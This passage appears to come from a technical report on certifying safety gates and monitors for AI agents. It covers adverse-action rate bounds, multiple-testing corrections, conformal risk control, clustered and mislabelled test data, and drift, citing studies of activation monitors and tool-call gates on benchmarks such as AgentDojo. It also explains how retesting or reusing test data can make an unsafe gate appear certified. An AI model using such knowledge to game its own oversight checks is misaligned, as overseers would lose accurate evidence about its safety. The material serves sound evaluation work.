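The name of a published rate is not a reliable guide to its denominator. Chen and colleagues' false-accept probability is a joint rate, and they show that dividing it by the share of bad parts gives the false-acceptance rate. Their main experiment reports the false-acceptance rate, which they call the "conditional" false accept. They inspected each part against one specification that it met and another that it failed, so half of the inspections should have ended in rejection. The joint rate in such a test is therefore half the conditional rate, whereas it would be a fiftieth of the conditional rate in a factory where 2% of parts are bad.

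The abbreviation FAR can also mislead, because many readers will take it to mean the false-acceptance rate. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification*, it stands for "false automated attribution risk", which is a joint rate. The biological-screen study uses clearer terms, calling errors among the cases that needed no action "false activation" and errors among the actions taken "false discovery".

The distinction matters when someone uses Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the causes of a false accept. The robot can pass a bad part only if it left a requirement off its list, matched a face of the part to the wrong face in the specification, or accepted a bad measurement. The probability of a false accept is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these errors:

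P(false accept) ≤ P(missing requirement) + F · c + R · m

Here F is the number of faces the robot has to inspect and R is the number of requirements. The highest error probability for any one face is c, and the highest for any one requirement is m. The errors don't have to be independent. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a way to audit the system rather than an unconditional guarantee, because it depends on the accuracy of the estimates put into it.

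Suppose an inspection covers two faces and three requirements, with a 0.5% chance of a missing requirement, c = 0.2% per face and m = 0.1% per requirement. The sum is 0.5% + 0.4% + 0.3%, so at most 1.2% of all inspections end in a false accept. If the robot passes at least 80% of parts, at most 1.2%/80% = 1.5% of the passed parts are bad, by the same division as α/ρ. If 5% of the parts that arrive are bad, the robot could still pass up to 1.2%/5% = 24% of those bad parts.

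## When the threshold was chosen with the same data

The bounds so far assume that the gate was final before anyone looked at the test split. But labelled actions are expensive, and a developer with only one labelled split may want to use it both to choose the gate's threshold and to bound the adverse-action rate at that threshold. The exact formula then gives a bound below the true rate with probability greater than δ, because a search for the threshold that looks best on the split tends to find one whose observed rate is below its true rate by chance.

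### Lucky candidates

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate gates, each on its own 600 authorized actions, and every gate has a true adverse-action rate of 0.7%. Each gate has a 1.5% chance of showing no adverse actions in its test, and the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 26%. The developer would naturally pick that gate and report a 95% bound of 0.50%, which is below its true rate. If all 20 gates had a true rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one showed no adverse actions would be 64%.

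Choosing among thresholds on a single risk score increases the chance of error less than choosing among separate gates does. A looser threshold authorizes everything a stricter one does and more, so their results are correlated, and trying 20 thresholds is not equivalent to running 20 independent tests. Still, trying a strict threshold that authorizes 598 actions and then a loose one that authorizes 947 can raise the chance of error from 5% to 7.6%, just as extending a test from 598 to 947 actions after a failure does.

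Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, measured the effect for a related problem. An operator wants to replace one policy, such as a rule for routing requests to language models, with a better one, and must judge the candidates using only the old policy's logs. A candidate is safe if at most a set share of its requests would exceed a cost budget. In one of their simulations, a naive rule searched the log for a good candidate and computed its bound from the same log without any penalty for the search. It certified unsafe candidates about 10% of the time at a nominal error level of 5%.

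### A fresh split or a smaller error level

The simplest remedy is to freeze the threshold first and compute the bound on a fresh test split. The bound is then valid no matter how many thresholds the developer tried or how haphazard the search was, and it can use the whole error level. But only part of the data goes into the bound, and if the chosen threshold fails on the test split, the developer can't fall back on a stricter one without correcting for the extra attempt.

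With the Bonferroni correction, all the data can be used both to choose the threshold and to bound its adverse-action rate. Before seeing any labels, the developer lists m candidate thresholds. The tester computes the exact bound for each at the error level δ/m instead of δ, and the developer may then use any candidate whose bound is within the tolerance. Each bound has at most a δ/m chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the m bounds is too low is at most m · δ/m = δ, however much the candidates overlap. The bound for whichever threshold the developer picks therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

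With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each bound uses an error level of 0.0025. A result of 0 out of 600 then gives 1 − 0.0025^(1/600), or 0.99%, instead of 0.50%. The cost rises slowly as the list grows, because it depends on the logarithm of m:

| Candidates | Bound after 0 out of 600 | Clean actions needed for a bound of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 598 |
| 5 | 0.76% | 919 |
| 20 | 0.99% | 1,196 |
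| 100 | 1.26% | 1,517 |
| 1,000 | 1.64% | 1,976 |

The two remedies give the same bound when there are twenty candidate thresholds and splitting uses half the data to choose among them. Suppose the developer can label 1,200 authorized actions, expects no failures, and sets δ to 0.05. Choosing on 600 actions and testing on the other 600 gives a bound of 0.50%. Using all 1,200 for both, with δ divided by 20, also gives 0.50%, because 0.05/20 equals 0.05². The Bonferroni correction gives a smaller bound than splitting if there are fewer than twenty candidates, and a larger one if there are more. Splitting gives a bound below 0.50% if choosing the threshold takes less than half the data.

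In the simulation by Bourigault and Bourigault, splitting the log took 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data as a method that used the whole log and corrected for the search. In another of their experiments, going from 2 candidate routers to 125 raised the log size needed for a 90% chance of success only from about 15,000 to 27,000 entries. They note as a weakness that the correction counts every candidate on the list, even duplicates that add nothing to the selection problem.

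*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows why a long list of candidate rules is a problem when data are scarce. The study compares five scores for deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer. An accepted answer corresponds to an authorized action, and an accepted answer that is wrong corresponds to an adverse action. The list contained 315 rules, one for each combination of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes, so each bound used an error level of about 0.00016. At that level, showing that the error rate is at most 5% takes 171 accepted images with no errors, compared with 59 for a single rule fixed in advance.

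With 250 labelled images, three of the scores had a threshold that accepted 178 images without an error, which gave a bound of 4.8%. The other two scores, which both used distances between the classifier's internal representations of images, couldn't meet the 5% tolerance at any threshold. A candidate list limited to one score's 21 thresholds and one sample size would have needed 118 clean images instead of 171, so it is worth leaving out candidates that nobody intends to use.

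The correction can also be much larger than needed to offset the luck involved in choosing the threshold. With 1,000 labelled images, one of Gogulapati's scores accepted 846 with 15 errors, an observed rate of 1.8%. The corrected bound was 4.0%, whereas the uncorrected one would have been about 2.7%. Among 10,000 further images, 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong, so the uncorrected bound would have held as well, but one classifier and one calibration sample isn't enough to tell how often that would happen.

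### Testing from strict to permissive

The developer usually knows that strict thresholds tend to be safer, but the Bonferroni correction doesn't use this knowledge. Fixed-order testing does. The developer lists the thresholds from strict to permissive before seeing the labels. The tester checks the strictest threshold at the full error level δ, moves on to the next if it passes, and stops at the first failure. The gate then uses the last threshold that passed.

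Suppose our example gate authorizes an action when its risk score is at or below a threshold, and the threshold of 0.3 gives the familiar 0 out of 600. The developer considers five thresholds, with a tolerance of 1%:

| Threshold | Authorized | Adverse | Bound at δ = 5% | Bound at δ = 1% (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0 | 1.49% | 2.28% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 0 | 0.75% | 1.14% |
| 0.3 | 600 | 0 | 0.50% | 0.76% |
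| 0.4 | 700 | 2 | 0.90% | 1.20% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 5 | 1.40% | 1.74% |

The Bonferroni correction certifies only the threshold of 0.3. Fixed-order testing passes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and stops at 0.5, so the gate can authorize 700 of the 1,000 proposals instead of 600.

The first row would have ended the procedure, because 200 authorized actions are too few to show that the rate is at most 1%, even if none is adverse. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) skips such thresholds. This is safe because the decision to skip depends only on how many actions the gate authorized, not on how they turned out.

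The overall chance of an error stays at or below 5% even though the procedure runs several tests at 5% each. Call a threshold bad if its true adverse-action rate is above the tolerance. The procedure can end up with a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one on the list, and the chance of this is at most δ. Passing more bad thresholds afterwards doesn't make an error more likely, because the error has already happened.

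The procedure's weakness is that an unlucky failure early in the list can stop it before it certifies any threshold. If a single adverse action had scored below 0.2, the bound at 0.2 would have been 1.18%, and the procedure would have stopped there. The bound at 0.3 would still have been 0.79%, so a developer would be strongly tempted to skip the failure and use that threshold. But the proof relies on stopping at the first failure, and a developer who continues is again picking the best of several tests. The order has to be fixed beforehand for the same reason.

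This problem can't arise for the false-acceptance rate or the joint rate. Their denominators don't depend on the threshold, so loosening it can only raise the count and the bound. If one threshold fails, all looser ones fail too. The tester can therefore try every threshold at the full error level, without a correction, and keep the loosest one that passes. Rahman and colleagues prove this for the fields of tool calls. The tester could choose too loose a threshold only if the exact bound were too low at one point, the boundary where the true rate crosses the limit, and that point doesn't depend on the data.

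In the example, the 95% bound on the joint rate is 0.63% at a threshold of 0.4 and 1.05% at 0.5, so 0.4 meets a 1% limit but 0.5 doesn't. Unlike the joint rate, the adverse-action rate can fall as the threshold loosens, because the change may add many harmless actions and few adverse ones. A looser threshold can therefore meet the limit even when a stricter one fails.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (2021) generalizes these corrections. For each candidate setting of a gate, it tests the hypothesis that the true rate is above the tolerance α. If k of the n authorized actions were adverse, the p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer if the true rate were exactly α. This is the binomial sum from the exact bound, with α in place of p. The p-value is at most δ exactly when the upper bound is at most α.

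The tester then applies any multiple-testing procedure that keeps the chance of any false certification at or below δ, such as the Bonferroni correction or fixed-order testing. The developer can choose any setting that passes, for instance the one that authorizes the most actions. The main advantage is that a setting can be anything, such as a pair of thresholds combined with a particular prompt. Such settings often have no obvious order from strict to permissive, in which case the Bonferroni correction is simpler.

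Brom compared the fixed-order version of Learn then Test with a much more common practice, which the paper calls the point rule. The point rule takes the loosest threshold whose observed rate meets the target, without computing a bound. The study covers models that receive a text, a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. A gate accepts an answer if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. The developer promises a minimum accuracy among accepted answers, usually 95% or 99%, so a 99% promise means a 1% tolerance for wrong answers.

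In the main experiment, Brom treated 2,000 labelled requests to a digital assistant as the whole population, so that the true accuracy at any threshold was known. Brom drew 1,000 of them at random with replacement, used each rule to choose a threshold from that sample, and checked the accuracy at that threshold on all 2,000. Repeating this 10,000 times gave the share of samples in which the accuracy fell short of the guaranteed level. Brom ran similar checks on 190 combinations of model, dataset and target, some with only 2,000 repetitions, and counted a guarantee as broken when this share was clearly above 5%.

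The point rule violated its guarantee in 147 of the 190 combinations, and Learn then Test did so in none. In the main experiment, whenever the target was hard enough to matter, the point rule failed in 39% to 53% of samples. Brom gives a rough explanation for a rate near one half. The rule loosens the threshold until the observed accuracy just meets the target, so the true accuracy at that threshold is close to the target and about equally likely to be above or below it.

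Keeping the promise meant accepting fewer answers. For one model, accessible only through its vendor's interface, the gate accepted an average of 659 answers per 1,000 under the point rule and 478 under Learn then Test. For an openly available model without further training, the averages were 277 and 89. A rule that accepts nothing also counts as keeping its promise, so the 190 successes include samples in which the gate accepted no answers.

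Brom's analysis was exploratory, and the guarantee was only approximate because the candidate thresholds came from the same sample. The contrast is still hard to dismiss because it appears in so many combinations. The result also applies only to new cases from the same population. On requests outside the 2,000, the Learn then Test guarantee failed too often in two of six checks.

The audit also tested a rule that skips over failures. It computed a Bayesian bound, very close to the exact one, for every threshold and kept the loosest that passed, even if a stricter one had failed. The rule accepted more answers than Learn then Test on average in 128 of the 190 combinations. It clearly exceeded the allowed failure rate in only one, at 5.5%, and six others were too close to call. That might be a reasonable tradeoff when the stakes are low, but nothing guarantees that the failure rate will stay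 this low. In three settings where skipping led to a much looser threshold, the promised bound failed to hold in 17% to 98% of the samples where the two procedures chose different thresholds.

### Conformal risk control and its floor

Conformal risk control, the method that Feng and colleagues use for phone agents, also chooses a threshold and gives a guarantee from the same data. It gets by with less data because it gives only an average guarantee. For a threshold τ, let k(τ) be the number of the n calibration proposals that are both adverse and authorized. The method takes the loosest threshold for which

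(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the maximum allowed joint rate. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen proposal as adverse and authorized. If the old proposals and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new proposal is adverse and authorized is at most α, on average over repeated calibrations.

With 1,000 calibration proposals and a budget of 1%, the rule accepts a threshold that lets through up to nine adverse actions, because (9 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is just under 1%. Requiring an exact 95% upper bound of at most 1% on the joint rate would allow only four. If no two proposals have the same score and the rule stops just short of the tenth adverse action, the true joint rate at the chosen threshold averages 0.999% over repeated calibrations, but it exceeds the 1% budget in about 46% of them.

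So conformal risk control can exceed the target rate nearly half the time, almost as often as the point rule, without breaking its guarantee, which covers only the average across calibrations. That is enough for a company that recalibrates thousands of phones separately and cares about the total harm. It is much less useful to a user with one gate, who will keep the same threshold for as long as the gate is in service, whether or not it meets the target.

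Even if no calibration proposal is both adverse and authorized, the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1), so this is the lowest budget the method can certify. A budget of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999. For the same limits, an exact 95% bound would require 299 and 2,995 cases, about three times as many, again with no proposal both adverse and authorized.

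In one experiment, Feng and colleagues used 1,075 calibration cases, which puts the floor at 0.09%, far below the experiment's 5% budget. At that budget, the formula allows 52 harmful executed actions in the calibration set. An exact bound at 95% confidence would allow about 41 if the cases were independent. The gap between the two guarantees narrows as the counts grow, and it is widest for the rare failures that most concern a gate's users.

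The floor did limit Rahman and colleagues, because they calibrate each type of field in a tool call separately. Fields that determine where an action goes had 145 to 531 calibration cases, depending on the language model, so their floor was between 0.2% and 0.7%. Credentials such as passwords were much rarer, with 0 to 22 in a calibration set. Their average floor ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% across models, too high for any model to meet a 1% budget. The average can be that high because the floor is 100% when a set contains no credentials.

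Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with destinations and commands, which lowered the floor to between 0.14% and 0.49%. The guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole, and the violation rate among credentials alone could be much higher. They saw no violations among the credentials, but they report this as an observation, not a guarantee. With only about 91 credential fields across all six models, the 95% bound on the credential violation rate would be about 3% even if none were violated, and a different formula would not make up for the missing data.

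### Testing again until the gate passes

A developer can also select a lucky result by testing repeatedly. Suppose every version of a gate has a true adverse-action rate just above the tolerance and passes a valid test 5% of the time. If the developer makes a small change after each failure and tests again on a fresh split, the chance of at least one pass is 40% after ten attempts. Each test is valid, but the developer would then deploy a version that passed by chance and whose true rate exceeds the tolerance.

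The developer can correct for this by dividing the error level δ among the attempts. The first attempt might use δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on, which adds up to at most δ however many attempts there are. At a tolerance of 0.5% and an overall level of 5%, the first attempt needs 736 clean actions, the second 875 and the third 1,013. Each later attempt needs about 138 more than the one before. The developer doesn't have to know in advance how many attempts it will take, but each one still needs new data.

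Reusing the test split for the next version of the gate is much worse. Suppose the test finds three adverse actions among 600 authorized ones, and the developer, having seen them, adds three rules that block exactly those actions. The second run then has 0 adverse actions out of 597, which gives a bound of 0.50%, although the gate may be no safer against any other action.

If new data are unavailable, an outside tester can limit the effect of reusing the split by keeping it secret, telling the developer only "pass" or "fail", and ending the tests at the first pass. The second version is then whatever the developer would build after one failure, the third is whatever they would build after two, and so on. Because the developer learns nothing else from the split, the list of versions is in effect fixed in advance, and dividing δ by the maximum number of versions is enough to keep the bound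 valid. This correction is no longer enough if the tester reveals the count or the failed actions, because the developer can then adapt to the data in many more ways.

Early stopping causes the same problem within a single test. If a tester monitors the results and stops as soon as the exact bound drops to 0.5%, a gate with a true rate of 0.5% has about an 11% chance of passing before its fourth failure, and that chance keeps growing if the test continues. Bourigault and Bourigault note that their own bound's validity for a fixed sample size doesn't justify optional stopping.

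### A bound that is valid at every look

A tester who wants to watch the results can use a version of the betting bound described earlier for severity scores. To test whether the true rate is at least α, the tester chooses a lower rate q, roughly what a good gate should achieve, before the test. After each authorized action, the tester multiplies the wealth, which again starts at 1, by

(1 − q)/(1 − α) if the action is harmless, or q/α if it is adverse

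The wealth rises slightly after each harmless action and falls sharply after each adverse one. If the true rate is exactly α, the average factor is (1 − α) · (1 − q)/(1 − α) + α · q/α = (1 − q) + q = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the tester loses on average. Statisticians call the wealth an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true.

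By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the tester can therefore check after every action and certify the gate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without deciding in advance how many checks to make.

For a tolerance of 0.5% and q = 0.1%, each harmless action multiplies the wealth by about 1.004 and each adverse action multiplies it by 0.2, so offsetting one adverse action takes about 401 harmless ones.

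| Adverse actions so far | Actions needed in a test of fixed size | Actions needed with looks at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 747 |
| 1 | 947 | 1,149 |
| 2 | 1,258 | 1,551 |
| 3 | 1,549 | 1,954 |

Being able to check the results during the test requires between 21% and 26% more data in each row. But a tester using a fixed-size test must choose a row in advance, whereas the betting test ends at whichever row the gate reaches first. A gate with a true rate of 0.1% has a 47% chance of passing at 747 actions and needs about 1,250 on average. The fixed test that allows three failures always takes 1,549 actions and fails such a gate 7% of the time.

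A poor guess for q makes the test longer but doesn't invalidate it. If the true rate is 0.2% and the tester bets as if it were 0.1%, the average test takes about 3,800 actions. Setting q to zero makes the largest possible bet. This brings the number of actions needed when none are adverse back down to 598, but the tester loses everything at the first adverse action. The calibration split is the natural source of a realistic q.

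The same bets give a confidence sequence, an upper bound that the tester can update after every action. The tester tracks a separate wealth for each possible rate above q, and the bound is the lowest rate whose wealth has reached 20. The true rate's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with 95% confidence the bound never falls below the true rate during the test. After 600 clean actions, the bound is 0.60%, compared with 0.50% for a test of fixed size.

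With a fixed q, this bound can never fall below q, so a very long test would gain from bets that adapt to earlier results. If the developer changes the gate during the test, the new version has to start again with a wealth of 1 and its own share of δ.

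## When the tested actions do not represent the deployed ones

The 0.50% bound in the example is valid only if the 600 authorized actions are independent, are labeled correctly, and come from the same population as the actions the gate will authorize in use. That population also has to stay the same once the gate is running, which is doubtful if somebody is trying to get past it. Neither the formula nor a test with no adverse actions can show whether these conditions hold.

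### Ten actions from one episode

So far, every action in the example came from a different session. Suppose instead that the 600 authorized actions came from 60 sessions, with ten in each. In the extreme case, the outcome of the first action in a session determines the outcomes of the other nine, so labelling those nine adds no evidence. The test then contains 60 independent results, and the exact bound after 0 adverse results out of 60 is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%.

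When errors cluster within episodes, the 0.50% bound can fail far more often than its 5% error level allows. If 2% of a gate's episodes go wrong and every action in them is adverse, its adverse-action rate is also 2%. The chance that 60 test episodes include no bad one is 0.98^60, or about 30%, and in each such test the 0.50% bound is false. If the errors were independent, the chance of finding no adverse action among 600 would be about five in a million.

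Strictly, 4.9% bounds the share of episodes with at least one adverse action. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the range that connects this share to the rate per action. If an episode has n chances for an error and each has probability p, the probability of at least one error lies between p and np. With ten actions per episode, an episode rate of 4.9% is compatible with an adverse-action rate from 0.49% to 4.9%. The low end applies if errors always occur alone, and the high end if all ten actions are errors whenever one is. A test with no errors can't show which end is closer to the truth, so the safe choice is 4.9%.

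Survey statisticians use a compromise called the design effect, dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of actions per episode and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same episode. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the 600 actions count as about 316 independent ones, and a test with no adverse actions gives an upper bound of roughly 0.94%. The result is approximate, and r has to come from other data, such as the calibration split. If adverse actions are rare there too, the estimate of r will be poor.

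Counting episodes assumes that the episodes are independent. If the 60 episodes came from only 12 task templates and the gate tends to fail on whole templates, the conservative count is 0 failures out of 12, which gives a bound of 22%. Counting episodes also assumes that bad episodes are no longer than good ones. Suppose 5% of episodes go wrong and each of those contains 40 authorized actions, because the agent keeps trying, while the others stop after eight. The bad episodes then contain 21% of all authorized actions, so a 5% bound on bad episodes would not bound the adverse-action rate at 5%. In that case it's better to make the claim about episodes.

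When a test finds adverse actions, dependence between actions usually shows up as bunching. If six adverse actions fell at random among 600 actions in 60 episodes, the chance that three of them shared an episode would be less than 1%. A tester who sees such a bunch should stop counting each action as an independent trial. When a test finds no adverse actions, the only evidence about dependence is the record of where the actions came from.

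### Test cases built from shared parts

Dependence is harder to notice when no single group contains the related cases. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) studies systems that decide whether two images show the same thing, such as the same product, bird or landmark. A model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system declares a match if two embeddings are similar enough. A false accept is a declared match between two different identities. Operators often choose the similarity threshold from all the pairs they can form in a calibration set. With 1,000 identities there are 499,500 pairs, but each identity appears in 999 of them, so a "hub", an identity that resembles many others, raises many similarity scores at once.

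Khazem repeatedly drew calibration sets from six image collections and set thresholds with an exact binomial bound that treated the pairs as independent. The true false-accept rate should have exceeded the target in at most 5% of draws. With 30 identities or fewer, it exceeded the target in a median of 8% of draws. With 3,000 or more, the median was 42% and the worst case was 55%. The bound became less reliable with more identities because it tightens as the number of pairs grows. That number grows with the square of the number of identities, faster than the real evidence does.

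Khazem's formula for the standard error of the observed rate depends on how unevenly false matches are spread across identities, which Khazem measured for eight combinations of image collection and model. With 1,000 identities and a target rate of 0.01%, those measurements imply a standard error 1.4 to 4 times as large as the binomial distribution predicts. At the upper end, half a million pairs estimate the rate only as precisely as about 31,000 independent pairs would.

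The simplest repair is to use each identity only once, which turns 1,000 identities into 500 separate pairs. The exact bound was then violated in at most 8% of draws, close to its nominal rate. But it gave a usable threshold in only 143 of 622 combinations of setting and target. Some targets were as low as one in ten million, while 500 pairs without a false accept can only show that the rate is below about 0.6%.

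Tests of gates can have the same structure. A tester might build 600 cases by combining 30 tasks with 20 sets of company files. Every task then appears in 20 cases and every set of files in 30, so one confusing set could cause 30 errors. At most 20 cases can be chosen so that no two share a task or a set of files. If the gate authorizes an action in each of these and none is adverse, the bound on the adverse-action rate is 13.9%. Writing another ten tasks for the same files would add 200 cases but would not raise the maximum above 20.

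### A judge that misses adverse actions

The binomial formula bounds the rate of actions *labelled* adverse. If a judge, human or machine, overlooks some adverse actions, the true rate is higher.

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of adverse authorized actions that it labels adverse, and let e be the share of harmless authorized actions that it wrongly labels adverse. If the true adverse-action rate is p, then

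P(labelled adverse given authorized) = s · p + e · (1 − p)

The second term is never negative, so s · p is at most the labelled rate. The test bounds the labelled rate at 0.498%, so the bound on p is 0.498%/s. For a judge that catches 80% of adverse actions, this is 0.498%/0.8, or 0.62%. To lower the bound to 0.50%, the tester needs 748 authorized actions with no adverse label instead of 598.

The division assumes that the sensitivity s is known, but in practice the tester has to estimate it by giving the judge actions that experts have already found to be adverse. Suppose the judge catches 40 out of 50. The best estimate of s is 80%, but those 50 actions may have been unusually easy to catch, so the tester needs a lower confidence bound on s and has to split the error level between the two estimates. With 2.5% for each, the labelled rate is at most 0.61% and s is at least 66%, which gives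 a bound of 0.92%, nearly twice the original figure. If the judge caught 160 out of 200 instead, the bound would fall only to 0.83%, because much of the increase comes from the stricter error level for the labelled rate.

The judge's measured sensitivity also depends on which adverse actions the experts supply. The formula uses the sensitivity for adverse actions that the gate *authorized*, which are the ones it classified as harmless. The 150 adverse proposals in the example would be convenient for testing the judge, but the gate recognized all of them as adverse. If the judge is a language model similar to the gate, it may miss the same adverse actions that the gate does. It could catch 80% of those 150 but only 30% of the ones the gate authorizes, which would make the bound 1.7%. A gate that judges its own decisions would find no adverse actions among those it authorized. A judge that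 works differently, for instance by inspecting the state of the files afterwards, is less likely to miss the same cases.

If experts check the "harmless" labels on a random 200 of the 600 actions and find nothing wrong, their review by itself supports a bound of only 1.5%. To support 0.50% without relying on the judge, they would have to review 598 of the 600 actions, so the judge would save them almost no work.

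False alarms are much easier to correct. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would produce about six adverse labels among the 600, which would give a bound of 1.96%. Experts can review those six and clear them. This review has to be part of the plan because it can only lower the count. It also doesn't find adverse actions that the judge missed.

### Calibrating on some groups and deploying on others

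Even with independent actions and perfect labels, the bound applies only to the population the tester sampled. If only the share of adverse proposals changes, Bayes' rule can adjust for it. That adjustment fails when the kind of work changes, because the gate may then be worse at detecting adverse proposals.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measures how much a change of group harms a bound. It studies detectors of faulty machines, which use sound, and detectors of AI-generated images. Each detector accepts an input if its risk score is at or below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Accepting a faulty machine or a fake image is an error. The error rate among accepted inputs therefore corresponds to the adverse-action rate, and the user sets a budget for it.

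They compared four ways of choosing the threshold. The naive rule is the point rule that Brom tested, which uses only the observed error rate. The other three, the certified rules, require an upper bound on the error rate to be within the budget. They compute this bound with Hoeffding's formula, the exact formula or a betting bound, and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds. The error level was 10%, so the certified rules were allowed to exceed the budget in up to 10% of trials.

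The sound data had 200 recordings for each of seven types of machine, half of them from faulty machines, and the recordings were scored in four ways. The image data had 800 real images and 100 fakes from each of seven generators. Zhou and Wang first divided each dataset at random, half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this 50 times. The naive rule exceeded its budget in 20% to 68% of the sound splits and 34% to 52% of the image splits. The certified rules did so in 0% to 2%.

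That good record is partly due to the system accepting very few inputs. The sound detectors were weak, and at budgets of 20% or less the certified rules abstained on nearly every recording. On the images, the exact bound let the system accept 10% of inputs at a 20% budget and 72% at a 40% budget, so the image results are better evidence that the bounds work.

Next they changed the way they divided the data. In a simulation with six groups that differed in how common and how recognizable the errors were, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. Here is how often the exact bound's threshold exceeded the budget in 100 trials:

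| Budget | Groups mixed at random | Tested on unseen groups | Unseen groups, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The first two columns used the same rules and data, so the increase comes from the change of groups. The 11% in the first row could exceed the permitted 10% by chance, but 27% and 30% are clearly too high.

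When Zhou and Wang held out three of the seven image generators in tests on real data, the exact bound's violations rose from 0% to 6% at a 20% budget, still within the permitted 10%. When they held out types of machine, violations rose from 0–2% to 18–26% for three of the four scoring methods. This was at a 40% budget, the only one at which the certified rules accepted more than a negligible number of recordings.

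The violations came from a few difficult groups. For one sound score, the exact bound exceeded the 40% budget in 63% of the trials with valves in the test set and in none of the others. For images at a 20% budget, the bound failed in every trial whose test set contained all three of the hardest generators, in 21% of trials with two of them, and in no trials with one or none.

Zhou and Wang computed a separate threshold for each calibration group, dividing the error level among the groups, and used the strictest. As the third column of the table shows, violations fell to the permitted level, but at the 10% budget the share of accepted inputs fell from 62% to 2%. Each threshold is computed from only part of the data, and the hardest group determines the threshold for all groups. The method also gives no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration set.

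A tester who knows how the mix of actions will change can get a lower bound than the worst group's by averaging the groups' bounds, weighted by the new mix. Suppose that 550 of the 600 authorized actions in the example were code edits and 50 were database changes, and that all 600 were harmless. A new customer uses the agent equally for both. With an error level of 2.5% for each kind, the bounds are 0.67% for code edits and 7.1% for database changes, and their average is 3.9%. The gate may be just as good at both, but 50 database changes are too few to show it. For any kind of action that the test left out, the bound is 100%.

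### A threshold that did not carry over

Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations and raise an alarm when a score is above a threshold. Gao set a limit on the rate of false alarms, which are the opposite error from an adverse authorized action, but the statistics are the same. Gao used independent safe cases to choose a threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false-alarm rate on new cases of the same kind within that limit. Gao then locked the threshold and ran the test once.

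One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with tools such as email and banking software. A threshold calibrated on 100 safe cases had an upper bound of 8.9% on its false-alarm rate, within the budget of 10%. On different tasks, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, even allowing for luck in the choice of threshold. The model, code and threshold were unchanged, so the likely cause is the difference between the tasks.

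On two other datasets, the same kind of monitor stayed within both its 5% and 10% budgets, and on AgentDojo the threshold for the 5% budget produced no false alarms. But nobody could have told from the calibration data which threshold would fail.

Comparing the test with a fresh sample from deployment can reveal such a change. Suppose the first 600 actions the gate authorizes in deployment include five adverse ones, after none in the test. If the rate were the same in both samples, each adverse action would be equally likely to fall in either, and the chance that all five fell in the second would be about 1 in 32. That is reasonable evidence that something has changed. Two adverse actions would be much weaker evidence, because the chance of both falling in the second sample would be about 1 in 4. The comparison can therefore detect large changes but is poor at ruling out small ones.

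Khazem also found that a bound can fail when the population changes. With thresholds set on six product categories and tested on six others, the binomial bound over pairs exceeded its target in up to 100% of draws.

### Evidence that ages

A gate's population can also change gradually. Deng addresses this problem in bank fraud, where investigators may discover a fraud weeks after the payment, so the labels a bank receives describe past payments.

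Deng proves that past labels alone can't bound the current rate. Two worlds can have identical records up to today, even though every payment the bank is now approving is honest in the first and fraudulent in the second. The bank sees the same data in both, so it makes the same decision, and any bound below 100% is wrong in the second. To get a useful bound, the bank has to assume something about how fast the rate can change.

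Deng's method therefore requires a declared drift allowance. Before looking at the labels, the organization states the largest increase in the rate per period that it considers possible. Multiplying this by the average age of the evidence gives the allowance, ρ. The bank may automate a decision only if U + ρ ≤ α, which is the same as testing against a stricter tolerance of α − ρ. With no adverse actions in the test, the number of authorized actions needed is

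n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − (α − ρ)), rounded up

For a tolerance of 1% at 95% confidence, this gives:

| Drift allowance (ρ) | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 0.25% | 398 |
| 0.50% | 598 |
| 0.75% | 1,197 |
| 0.90% | 2,995 |
| 1.00% or more | no number is enough |

Once the allowance for drift reaches the tolerance, a larger sample no longer helps. More old data would give a more precise estimate of the past rate, but the assumed drift alone could have raised the rate above the tolerance since then.

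The same calculation shows how long a test result remains valid. The example's bound of 0.50% is 0.50 percentage points below a 1% tolerance. If the tester thinks the rate could rise by 0.1 points a month, the result is valid for five months. If the tester waits 30 days for late harm to appear, the first of those months will have passed before the tester computes the bound.

The margin for drift is often small. In Deng's bank example, the bound was 1.906% before any allowance for drift, just under the 2% limit. The labels were 15 days old on average, so assuming a rise of 0.007 percentage points a day would have pushed the bound over the limit and blocked approval. Of the 2,777 payments approved in that period, 1.48% turned out to be fraudulent, compared with 1.28% in the older sample. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

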